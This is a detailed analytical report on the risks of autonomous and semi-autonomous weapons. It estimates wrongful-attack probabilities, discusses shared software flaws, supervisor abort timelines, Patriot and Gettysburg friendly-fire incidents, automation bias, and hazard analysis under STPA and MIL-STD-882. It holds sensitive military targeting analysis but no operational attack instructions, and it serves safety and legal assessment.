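In the larger box, the drone's extra missiles more than double the chance of hitting the launcher, but they also almost triple the average number of wrongful attacks. Reporting only the chance of a hit would hide that increase. Programming the drone to stop once it has hit the launcher would not solve the problem, because its software classifies every lorry it attacks as a launcher, so the drone would stop after its first mistake, like the single-shot munition.

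Beyond a certain number, extra missiles barely increase the expected number of wrongful attacks. With unlimited missiles, the drone would make two wrongful attacks on average in the larger box, hardly more than it would with four missiles. Kish found something similar in his commander's case, where five warheads performed about as well as an infinite number.

### Many weapons with one flaw

The calculations so far assume that each error is independent of the others, but errors in copies of the same software are not. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The fault was in the software they shared, so having more aircraft gave no protection against it. He therefore tells armed forces to consider the damage that all the weapons of one type in operation at the same time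 could do.

If a force launches 20 munitions in each operation, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful attack, the average is one wrongful attack per operation. If the errors are independent, about a third of operations have none, and only about one in 400 has five or more. If the errors instead come from a shared flaw, which appears in one operation in 20 and makes all the munitions attack the wrong target, the average is still one per operation, but 19 operations out of 20 have no wrongful attacks and the other has 20.

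A shared flaw also makes a good safety record misleading. There is a 60 per cent chance that the force will complete ten operations without seeing the flaw. Its staff could then report 200 flights without a wrongful attack, but these amount to only ten tests of whether the flaw exists, because the flights within each operation all met the same conditions.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of lookalike. A munition has a 5 per cent chance of misidentifying the first kind as a target, 10 per cent for the second and 20 per cent for the third. The three kinds make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the lookalikes, so the average chance of an error is 10 per cent. If one munition has already misidentified an object, though, the object is more likely to be of the most confusing kind, and the chance that a second munition will also misidentify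 it rises to 14.5 per cent. The chance rises because some objects are more confusing than others, even when the software has no fault. The angle of approach can have the same effect, so Jacques recommends sending munitions along different routes so that they do not all approach a confusing object from the same side.

Using one munition to check another reduces wrongful attacks only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose the commander sends two munitions together and neither attacks unless both classify the object as a launcher. If their errors are independent, both mistake the same lorry for a launcher once in 10,000 encounters, and the chance of a wrongful attack in the 25-square-kilometre box falls from 25 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The chance of hitting the launcher hardly changes, at 64 per cent, because fewer false attacks make up for the times when one munition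 fails to recognise it. If their errors are identical, the second munition repeats every mistake and the chance of a wrongful attack stays at 25 per cent. Two munitions with the same software and the same view will probably be much closer to the second result.

Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. That seems right in general, but it is less true when people all rely on the same records, as the reviewers of the Minab target apparently did.

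### From a probability to a judgement about proportionality

The rule of proportionality concerns the civilian harm an attacker expects, so a planner needs to turn the probabilities into an estimate of harm. This example assumes that every lookalike is a civilian lorry carrying two people, that an attack on a lorry kills both, and that an attack on the launcher destroys it and kills 0.1 bystanders on average. Expected civilian deaths are then 0.25 × 2 + 0.63 × 0.1, or about 0.56, for the 25-square-kilometre task and about 1.29 for the 100-square-kilometre task.

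Enlarging the box also reduces the expected military advantage, because the larger search is less likely to destroy the launcher. Dividing the expected civilian deaths by the chance of success gives about 0.9 deaths for each launcher destroyed in the smaller box and 3.7 in the larger one, roughly four times as many.

This information is useful, but it doesn't determine whether the attack is proportionate, because there is no agreed way to weigh lives against the destruction of a launcher. The value of destroying the launcher also depends on the situation. Stopping it from firing on a crowded field hospital may justify a risk that would be indefensible if it were out of rockets. Someone who understands the battle has to make that judgement, and reasonable commanders could disagree.

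The rule of precautions applies even to a proportionate attack, so a low number of expected civilian deaths does not excuse a careless plan. There is also a question about which deaths to count. Deaths beside a real launcher are clearly incidental harm, but deaths in a lorry that the weapon attacked by mistake also raise the question of distinction. A planner who expects one attack in four to hit civilians directly should ask whether the weapon is fit for this task before weighing expected deaths against the value of destroying the launcher.

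The estimate also needs good evidence behind it. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a method from climate-risk research that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. They add a third criterion, the strength of the background knowledge, which includes how relevant the data are, whether the assumptions are valid and whether experts agree. A 25 per cent estimate based on winter trials and a recent traffic survey deserves more weight than a guess of 25 per cent. Blanchard and colleagues treat the amount of risk a community will accept as a separate matter. The people in the lorries, for example, would probably set a different limit from the brigade's. Blanchard and colleagues admit that it is hard to say which community should decide when the risk crosses borders.

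### How far to trust the numbers

The least reliable inputs are d and p. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, takes d, the density of lookalikes, from "readily available battlespace intelligence". This is optimistic, because intelligence staff count enemy launchers carefully but have little reason to count forestry lorries, and the number of lorries may change between a weekday and a Sunday. The value of p is uncertain because recognisers can fail outside the conditions in which they were tested.

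If the true values of d and p could each be half or double the estimate, the chance of a wrongful attack in the 25-square-kilometre box could be anywhere from 7 to 63 per cent. A planner should give that range instead of a single figure of 25 per cent. The calculation is better for comparing tasks, because a box four times the size is much riskier at both ends of the range. If the extra ground has a similar density of lookalikes, the chance of a wrongful attack rises from 7 to 25 per cent at the low end and from 63 to 90 per cent at the high end.

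The two inputs must also describe the same objects. Suppose analysts count all lorries and get two per square kilometre, while testers measure p only on log lorries and get 20 per cent. Multiplying the figures gives ten expected false attacks in the box, a large overestimate because most lorries look nothing like a launcher. The opposite mistake, counting only log lorries but measuring p on lorries of every kind, is more dangerous because it produces a large underestimate.

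The model places civilians at random, whereas they actually gather in villages, markets and sawmill yards. Even if all 50 lorries in the 25-square-kilometre box stood in one yard, the chance of a wrongful attack would be about 24 per cent instead of 25, because half the time the munition would reach the launcher's position before the yard. But the consequences would be worse, since a warhead that explodes in a crowded yard can kill people around the lorry as well as in it. The launcher's crew may also park near the yard deliberately, so the target's position may not be random either.

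Movement is harder to account for. Kish assumes all targets and lookalikes are stationary, although he says moving ones will have to be addressed eventually. On a busy road, new lorries keep entering the box during a 40-minute search, so the number of lookalikes depends on time as well as area. A traffic jam or a column of refugees could multiply the density of lookalikes within minutes of launch.

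Enemies can change the inputs on purpose. If they put about five convincing decoys in the box, each as likely to draw an attack as a real launcher, the chance of hitting the real launcher falls from 63 to 18 per cent. The chance of hitting a lorry also falls, from 25 to about 9 per cent, because the munition usually hits a decoy first. Decoys can still increase the overall risk of wrongful harm if the commander responds by sending more munitions, each of which puts the lorries at risk again, or if the enemy places the decoys next to houses.

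Averages are least useful for rare, large accidents. A task with a one in 100 chance of destroying a bus carrying 50 people has the same expected number of deaths, 0.5, as a task with a one in four chance of destroying a lorry carrying two. Few commanders would consider the tasks equivalent. Destroying the bus could turn allies against the campaign, and attacking the wrong country's radar could widen a war. A count of expected deaths would not include either of these effects.

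The one in 100 is also the figure that planners know least about. A force can learn how often its munitions mistake lorries for launchers by flying them past many lorries, but a few dozen trials are not enough to learn how often an unusual combination of weather, software and traffic will lead to a disaster. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex systems to argue that designers often cannot predict the rate of such failures accurately. If he is right, planners may enter a very small probability for the worst case only because nobody has seen it happen yet.

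## When human supervision catches a wrong task or attack

A person who supervises an autonomous weapon can sometimes stop an attack that the planners did not foresee. To do that, the supervisor needs information about the target, enough time, an understanding of how the system fails, the authority to intervene and a control that works. If any of these is missing, the attack will probably go ahead despite the supervision.

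### What a supervisor can catch

Suppose the brigade commander's munition sends video to an operator who can call it off. If the munition picks out the forestry truck in the snow, she may recognise the logs. If a mistyped digit has sent it to the wrong valley, the video shows a truck with rocket tubes, just as she expects, and she will probably let the attack proceed. She would need a map of allied positions next to the video to catch the wrong digit, and the commander's original order to catch a missing restriction around the village, because the task on her screen does not contain the restriction.

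An operator who knows that nobody has tested the recogniser in snow has much more reason to double-check every truck than one who has heard only that it was right in 95 of 100 trials.

Sometimes the right information reaches someone who cannot act on it directly. In September 2016, the coalition launched air strikes on forces aligned with the Syrian government near Dayr az Zawr, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. Pellerin's *US Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr az Zawr investigation* reports that during the attack, a Russian official told the coalition's air operations centre about the mistake over a flight-safety hotline. Whoever took the call still had to convince someone with authority over the strike, who then had to reach the aircrews.

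An order to stop also has to reach the weapon, and it cannot if jamming has cut the link. One operator may also have too many weapons to watch. If 20 munitions each flag six objects during a 40-minute search, and a proper check takes 25 seconds, the operator needs 50 minutes to check them all.

### When an abort comes too late

Suppose the munition selects the forestry truck as its target from a kilometre away and dives at 50 metres a second, so it will hit the truck in 20 seconds. The operator has an abort button, but she needs the duty officer's permission to press it.

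| Step | Time taken | Time since the munition chose the truck |
|---|---|---|
| The video reaches the operator | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| She notices that the attack has begun | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| She recognises the logs | 6 seconds | 13 seconds |
| She gets permission to abort | 12 seconds | 25 seconds |
| The command reaches the munition | 1 second | 26 seconds |
| The munition pulls out of its dive | 3 seconds | 29 seconds |

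The munition hits the truck while she is still waiting for the duty officer. A link twice as fast would save only a second and a half. Letting her abort on her own authority would save 12 seconds, and the munition would pull out with three seconds to spare. But if she took ten seconds to recognise the logs instead of six, she would again be too late.

An average response time can hide late aborts. If operators need 10 seconds in half of all cases and 24 seconds in the other half, their average is 17 seconds, but half of their aborts would come too late to stop a 20-second attack.

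A real example of this timeline occurred in the Red Sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets returning to their aircraft carrier. The ship's crew had identified the jets as enemy missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed just behind the other jet. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* gives the times from the navy's investigation. The ship fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. universal time. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed signs that a supposed enemy missile was a friendly aircraft, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

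An order after two minutes would probably have been too late for both jets. It could still have mattered for a third, which the cruiser had targeted but did not fire on. Other people called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### The Patriot's automatic mode

The American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had crews, working controls and rules on when to fire. Engineers originally designed the Patriot to shoot down enemy aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving its performance against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

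The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years before writing *Patriot Wars* (2017), which traces the logic of automatic mode to Safeguard. That 1970s system was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whereas the Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the army introduced the Patriot in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode.

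Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to control each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the army came out of the war with great confidence in the system. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode. In the following years, the army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

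In 2003 the Patriots' role was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the procedures were largely automatic and that the army had taught operators to trust the software. Those procedures and that training would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews were working with many friendly aircraft overhead.

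### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria covered many types of missile from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

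The crew then checked the aircraft's identity using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The battery could check the encrypted code, but the Tornado did not reply. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit display did not show. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry counted the missing code as a contributing factor, although it would not have helped if the power failure had stopped both kinds of reply.

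The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Patriot's software already treated it as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew got no reply either, they were mostly seeing the same fault again, but they may have taken it as confirmation.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. They also lacked a wider view of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew launched the missile themselves, and the inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous" only in the sense that it worked apart from its battalion headquarters.

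American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators blamed the aircraft's transponder, the device that sends the IFF reply, and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight groups of contributing factors. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another such loss, because repairing the transponder would have protected only that aircraft.

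### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, eleven days after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Published accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the summary that US Central Command released. Two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. Their reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how the operators had confused a jet with a much faster missile.

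In Hawley's account, the original alarm came from radar interference, which had produced a false track: the screen showed a moving object that did not exist. Since the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before firing. The battalion's tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". He wanted only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and one did. The interceptor's sensor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

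In a third version, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited by Brookings, an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without examining the available information himself.

Hawley's account seems the most convincing, because it explains where the false missile came from and he later studied the incidents for the army. It may also be compatible with the official summary, which could have treated the order to make the launchers ready as an order to fire. If Hawley is right, the loss was partly a tasking error, since the order had an effect that the person giving it did not intend. The standby rule worked as a safeguard only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in.

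An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the armed forces changed

After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. Getting approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop, so the restriction did no harm. It could have done serious harm, because the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, according to the Defense Science Board.

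The board recommended giving operators more control. The army increased oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming expert. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

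According to Brookings, a later army manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This division is sensible, but it depends on the system first classifying each object correctly. It might not have protected either of the aircraft lost in 2003, because the Patriot had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and had reported a ballistic missile where the other was flying.

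### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. It can also make people miss a danger because the machine has not reported one. Hawley lists unwarranted trust in the system among the main causes of the Patriot shoot-downs.

Training can unintentionally encourage this bias. If every missile symbol in a drill represents a real missile, a crew that fires at every symbol gets a perfect score, and stopping to check only slows it down. Hawley therefore wants training to include difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

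Boredom makes checking harder. After the shoot-downs, the general in charge of the army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that people are very bad at watching a machine for long periods and then taking over at short notice, and that designers should not rely on them to do it. But current systems are not good enough to work without anyone watching.

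Crews can have a strong automation bias and still make fewer errors with the machine's advice than without it. Suppose crews without advice fire on 10 per cent of the friendly aircraft they are shown. With advice, they fire on 2 per cent of those the software correctly labels as friendly and 30 per cent of those it wrongly labels as hostile. Wrong advice triples their error rate, which is a strong automation bias. But if the software mislabels only one friendly aircraft in 20, crews with advice will fire on 3.4 per cent of all the friendly aircraft, about a third of the rate without it. The advice increases errors overall only if the software mislabels more than about 29 per cent of friendly aircraft.

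The danger is that mistakes are concentrated in certain situations. Software that correctly identifies 95 per cent of friendly aircraft might misidentify almost every one that has a broken transponder and is descending towards a battery. Crews would be safer ignoring the software's advice about those aircraft, but they cannot tell from the screen which ones they are.

Distrust causes mistakes too. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on checking each one may let some through. Hawley supports highly automated defence in that situation.

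### When people choose the wrong target

People also attack the wrong targets when no software has misled them. On 23 March 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah in Iraq. Investigators concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). During the same war, an American aircrew fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile site.

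Better procedures do not always prevent such errors. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which had just arrived in the Red Sea, fired two interceptors at an American MQ-9 drone, which survived only because both missed. The Germans had first asked nearby allies about the aircraft, which was flying with its transponder off, according to Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*. This was the right check, but it failed to identify the drone.

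The captain of the USS Gettysburg also made his own decision to fire. The sailors on watch did not know that the ship's IFF system was not working properly. TWZ reports that the navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in its ships' combat software after the incident, but its investigators still held the captain responsible. In another case, American forces killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, because they mistook him for an al-Qaeda target. US Central Command (CENTCOM) concluded that the strike had nevertheless complied with the law of war.

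Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in 2015 that fighting robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban would therefore be premature. Scharre cites his essay and acknowledges that people make mistakes and commit deliberate atrocities in war. Arkin's conclusion is plausible for some situations, partly because a machine does not fire out of fear or revenge. An uncrewed weapon can also take risks that a crew would not. According to Brookings, Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses wants armed forces to use this advantage by having machines wait or move closer before they fire.

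The Tornado case supports Lewis's idea, since waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them, but a battery with nobody inside could have waited, at the risk of losing a radar. Waiting would work less well for a battery that was the only protection for nearby troops. Designers would also have to program the machine to wait, and they could just as easily program it to fire early.

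### A person as a limit on the damage

Scharre accepts that machines may outperform people in normal conditions. He argues for keeping a person involved mainly because a person can limit the damage after a first wrongful attack. Someone who sees a semi-autonomous weapon's attack go wrong can refuse to approve the next one, whereas an autonomous weapon might continue until it ran out of ammunition.

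The Patriot record partly supports this argument. People recognised that they had shot down the Tornado and changed how they used the launchers. The new procedure did not prevent the second loss, but the restrictions that followed ended the shoot-downs. An unsupervised system with the same software would have kept the same broad criteria until somebody changed them.

A case from Kuwait shows how human supervision can fail. On 2 March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to the US statement in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members survived. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles at the three aircraft,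 which he mistook for enemies. If so, having a person approve each shot did not limit the damage, because he made the same mistake every time.

A person can stop a series of wrongful attacks only after learning that the first one was wrong. A drone operator who sees the wreckage of a lorry before choosing the next target has a chance to stop, but a pilot who fires at three distant aircraft may learn nothing between shots. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest for weapons that attack slowly and send back clear evidence of what they hit.

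### How to compare people and machines fairly

Records from past wars are not enough for a fair comparison, partly because the error rate depends on what one counts. The Patriots fired in 11 engagements in 2003, nine against real missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were wrong. They shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 friendly sorties. The rate would be smaller still if one counted every time the batteries could have observed a friendly aircraft, which the Defense Science Board estimated to be in the millions. A comparison with human pilots would have to use the same measure for both.

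The Patriot losses also involved both human and machine errors, so they cannot be counted as only one or the other. The software made the first mistake, the crews or their commanders failed to correct it, and faulty equipment made it harder to notice. A fair test would compare people working alone, software working alone, and people supervising the software. All three would face the same targets with the same information, since people with a full picture of the airspace would have an advantage over software with a single radar.

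Researchers would need to record missed enemy missiles, attacks on friendly aircraft and civilians, and how many wrongful attacks followed the first one before someone stopped the system. They could use that last count to test Scharre's argument directly, and the number of first mistakes to test Arkin's. The results might differ by task, with software doing better against many incoming missiles at once and people doing better at noticing that an unidentified aircraft is lining up to land at a friendly airfield.

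The sessions should last for hours with little happening, because a supervisor who expects an alarm every few minutes will be more alert than one on a real night shift. They should include broken transponders, false tracks and ambiguous orders, without warning the crews. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still happened when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script.

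## Hazard analysis before a weapon is used

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers and planners do it while they can still change the design, the task or the decision to launch, so it can prevent attacks that a supervisor would notice too late. Of the three methods described here, one starts from the weapon's parts, another from an accident, and the third from an order. They differ in how well they find a wrong task.

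### Starting from a part or an accident

In failure mode and effects analysis, an analyst lists the weapon's parts and asks how each could fail, what would happen and how anyone would notice. For example, the munition's satellite-navigation receiver could give a false position, the munition would then search the wrong valley, and a mismatch with the backup receiver would reveal the error. The analyst records these failures in a long table, and engineers usually rank them by severity and likelihood.

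This method covers hardware thoroughly, but its table lists parts, so a mistyped grid reference has no obvious place in it. Analysts can add rows for human errors, such as "officer enters the wrong digit", but they would probably still miss a task that was correct when the officer entered it and became wrong an hour later.

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a diagram, puts its immediate causes underneath, and repeats this for each cause. An "or" junction means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an "and" junction means all of them must occur.

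Suppose the accident being analyzed is a munition searching the wrong valley. An officer mistypes the position in one task in 200, and a second officer misses one in ten of these mistakes, so a wrong digit gets through once in 2,000 tasks. The receiver gives a false position on one flight in 1,000, and the backup misses one in ten of these errors, which adds one flight in 10,000. The total is 6 in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities at an "and" junction is valid only if the causes are independent. If the second officer checks the digits against the same wrong page, the check catches none of these mistakes and the total rises to 51 in 10,000.

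A fault tree can include a wrong task, provided the analyst thinks of it. Software failures are harder to include, because nobody has a sound figure for how often target-recognition software will fail in conditions outside its tests. A cautious convention in American defence work is to set the probability of a software error at 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure.

### Starting from an order

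Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from the orders that people and software give. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed".

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps. First, analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the conditions, called hazards, that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders and what information comes back. Third, they ask when it would be harmful to give each order, not give it, give it too early or too late, or leave it in force for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each of these situations could arise.

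Many of the causes lie in the process model, STPA's term for the picture of the situation that a person or program acts on. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that turns off a spacecraft's thrusters in mid-air because its process model is wrong. A similar error probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators thought that the sensors and software had worked as designed, but that the software had registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up.

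| Method | What the analyst starts with | What it produces | Can it find a wrong task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode analysis | A list of parts and how each can fail | A table of effects | Only if someone adds human work to the list |
| Fault tree | One accident | A diagram of causes, sometimes with a probability | Yes, if the analyst thinks of it as a cause |
| STPA | Losses, and a diagram of orders and feedback | Harmful orders, their causes and safety requirements | Yes, because the analyst examines every order even if nothing has broken |

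*Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* claims that traditional methods don't provide the information needed to prevent losses in systems that rely heavily on software and autonomy. This seems right for tasking errors, but it is too strong for faults like the faulty receiver, which failure mode analysis handles well. Leveson is also not a neutral judge of STPA, her own method. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a planner who wants to compare two tasks also needs to calculate those.

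### An order to hunt lorries

Suppose a brigade commander wants to stop rockets from reaching the enemy's launchers. An operator will order a munition to search an area five kilometres square around a supply road for 40 minutes and attack canvas-covered army lorries. The losses to prevent are the deaths of civilians or allied soldiers and further shelling of the brigade. One hazard is that the munition searches an area containing lorries that match its target profile but that it must not attack. Another is that the enemy's lorries reach the launchers. The operator learns what is on the road from scouts and the munition's video.

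| The order to search is... | Why this is harmful | Possible cause | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Refugees are already on the road in old army lorries | The latest picture of the road is two hours old | The operator must have pictures of the whole box from the last ten minutes |
| Not given | The enemy gets more rockets and shells the brigade | The operator thinks another unit has the job | The commander must name one person to give the order and report back |
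| Cancelled | The munition flies to its preset crash site, where refugees are resting | Staff chose the site yesterday and nobody has checked it since | The site must be somewhere people cannot easily reach, such as a lake |
| Given too early | An allied patrol in similar lorries is still in the box | The patrol used local time and headquarters used universal time | The patrol must report that it has left before the munition can arm |
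| Given too late | The enemy has passed and civilians are using the road again | Approval took an hour | The approval must expire after 15 minutes |
| Left in force too long | A refugee column enters the box after 25 minutes | News of the column does not reach the operator, or jamming blocks her cancellation | The munition must stop searching unless she renews the order every ten minutes |

An analyst who looked only for broken parts would miss the danger to the refugee column, because every part of the weapon may be working when the column enters the permitted attack area. The recogniser correctly identifies a model of army lorry in the column, and the munition is within that area and its time limit. A scout may even have seen the column and reported it to an office that deals with civilians but has no communication link to the operator.

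Renewal also makes checking the surroundings more practical. If the refugees can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, staff who authorise a 40-minute search have to check the roads for 20 kilometres around the box to be sure that no column can reach it before the search ends. With renewal every ten minutes, they have to check only five kilometres each time.

The requirements can conflict. If the munition stops searching whenever it receives no renewal, the enemy can protect its lorries by jamming the link. This leads to the same loss as never giving the order. Analysts can show the commander this conflict, but she has to decide which harm is worse. With refugees known to be nearby, stopping seems the better choice.

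Analysts can search for harmful situations systematically instead of relying only on imagination. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes a harmful order in four parts: who gives it, whether they give it or fail to, what the order is, and in what circumstances. In its example, an operator orders a train's doors to open while the train is moving. The analyst lists the conditions that matter, such as whether the train is moving and whether it is at the platform, and checks the order in every combination of them.

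For the munition, the conditions might be whether refugees are near the box, whether an allied patrol is inside it, whether the pictures are recent and whether the link works. These four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations. A team that never thought of refugees would carefully check only the eight combinations of the other three conditions and miss the risk to the refugees.

### Rating the risk

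An analysis like this can produce hundreds of possible harms, so somebody has to decide which matter most. The American armed forces rate them with MIL-STD-882, whose edition E is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current version appears to be edition E with Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which a standards catalogue still listed as current in June 2026. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that an edition F was possible, but that edition does not seem to have appeared.

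Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and lists requirements for reducing it among those a weapons programme may have to document. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, quotes the Pentagon action plan behind the change. The plan called for safety reviews to cover features such as an abort after launch. Hales does not list the risk matrix among the changes, so the 2012 version should still apply.

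The matrix combines the severity of an accident with its probability.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard classifies an accident as Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least 10 million dollars. An accident is Critical if it could put three people in hospital or cost at least a million dollars, Marginal if it could cause an injury that leads to a lost day of work, and Negligible if it is less severe than that. The standard also has a probability level called Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. Separate rules specify which officials may accept each level of risk.

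A weapons programme may set its own numerical ranges for the probability levels if it documents them. Suppose the munition's programme office defines Remote as between one flight in a million and one in 1,000, and Frequent as at least one in ten. The munition is approved for hunting rocket launchers in summer, on open ground that civilians have left, and the rate estimated from trials is one wrongful attack in 3,000 flights, which is Remote. An attack on a lorry could kill the driver, so the severity is Catastrophic. Together, these ratings make the risk Serious.

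A brigade then improvises and sends the same munition to search the wooded ridge in snow, where the chance of a wrongful attack might be 63 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. The severity is still Catastrophic, but the probability is now Frequent, which makes the risk High. If the brigade relied on the Serious rating in the programme's files, it would underestimate the chance of a wrongful attack by a factor of almost 2,000.

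The standard does not allow a rating to carry over like this. It requires analysts to consider the intended use and the surroundings, and requires the programme office to watch for changes in missions, users and software after the weapon enters service. If a change raises the risk, an official has to accept the risk again. But the office can reassess only the changes it hears about, and a unit that improvises under fire may not report the change.

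The matrix is also too coarse to compare many weapon tasks. The death of one lorry driver and the deaths of 50 bus passengers are both rated Catastrophic. Chances of 25 and 63 per cent are both rated Frequent, so the brigade could more than double its risk without changing the rating. Damage to civilian services can be rated too low. If staff counted only the repair bill, the loss of a 50,000-dollar water pump would be Negligible, even if it left a town without water. The definition of civilian harm in Change 1 covers essential services, but the money thresholds do not measure their value to the people who depend on them.

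The standard's ranking of remedies is more useful for choosing safeguards. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design change that reduces it, a built-in safety device, a warning device and, last, procedures and training. For accidents that could be Catastrophic or Critical, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. On this ranking, a munition that stops by itself unless it receives a renewal is a better safeguard than instructing staff to cancel the search if they hear of refugees.

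### How much control the software has

Under MIL-STD-882, analysts sort each software function by how much control it has over dangerous equipment. They do this because nobody can estimate software's chance of failure from past records the way engineers do for hardware.

| Software control category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no planned way for anyone or anything to intervene safely | A munition that selects and attacks targets without a link |
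| Semi-autonomous | Has similar control, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | A munition with a separate device that can abort its attack in time |
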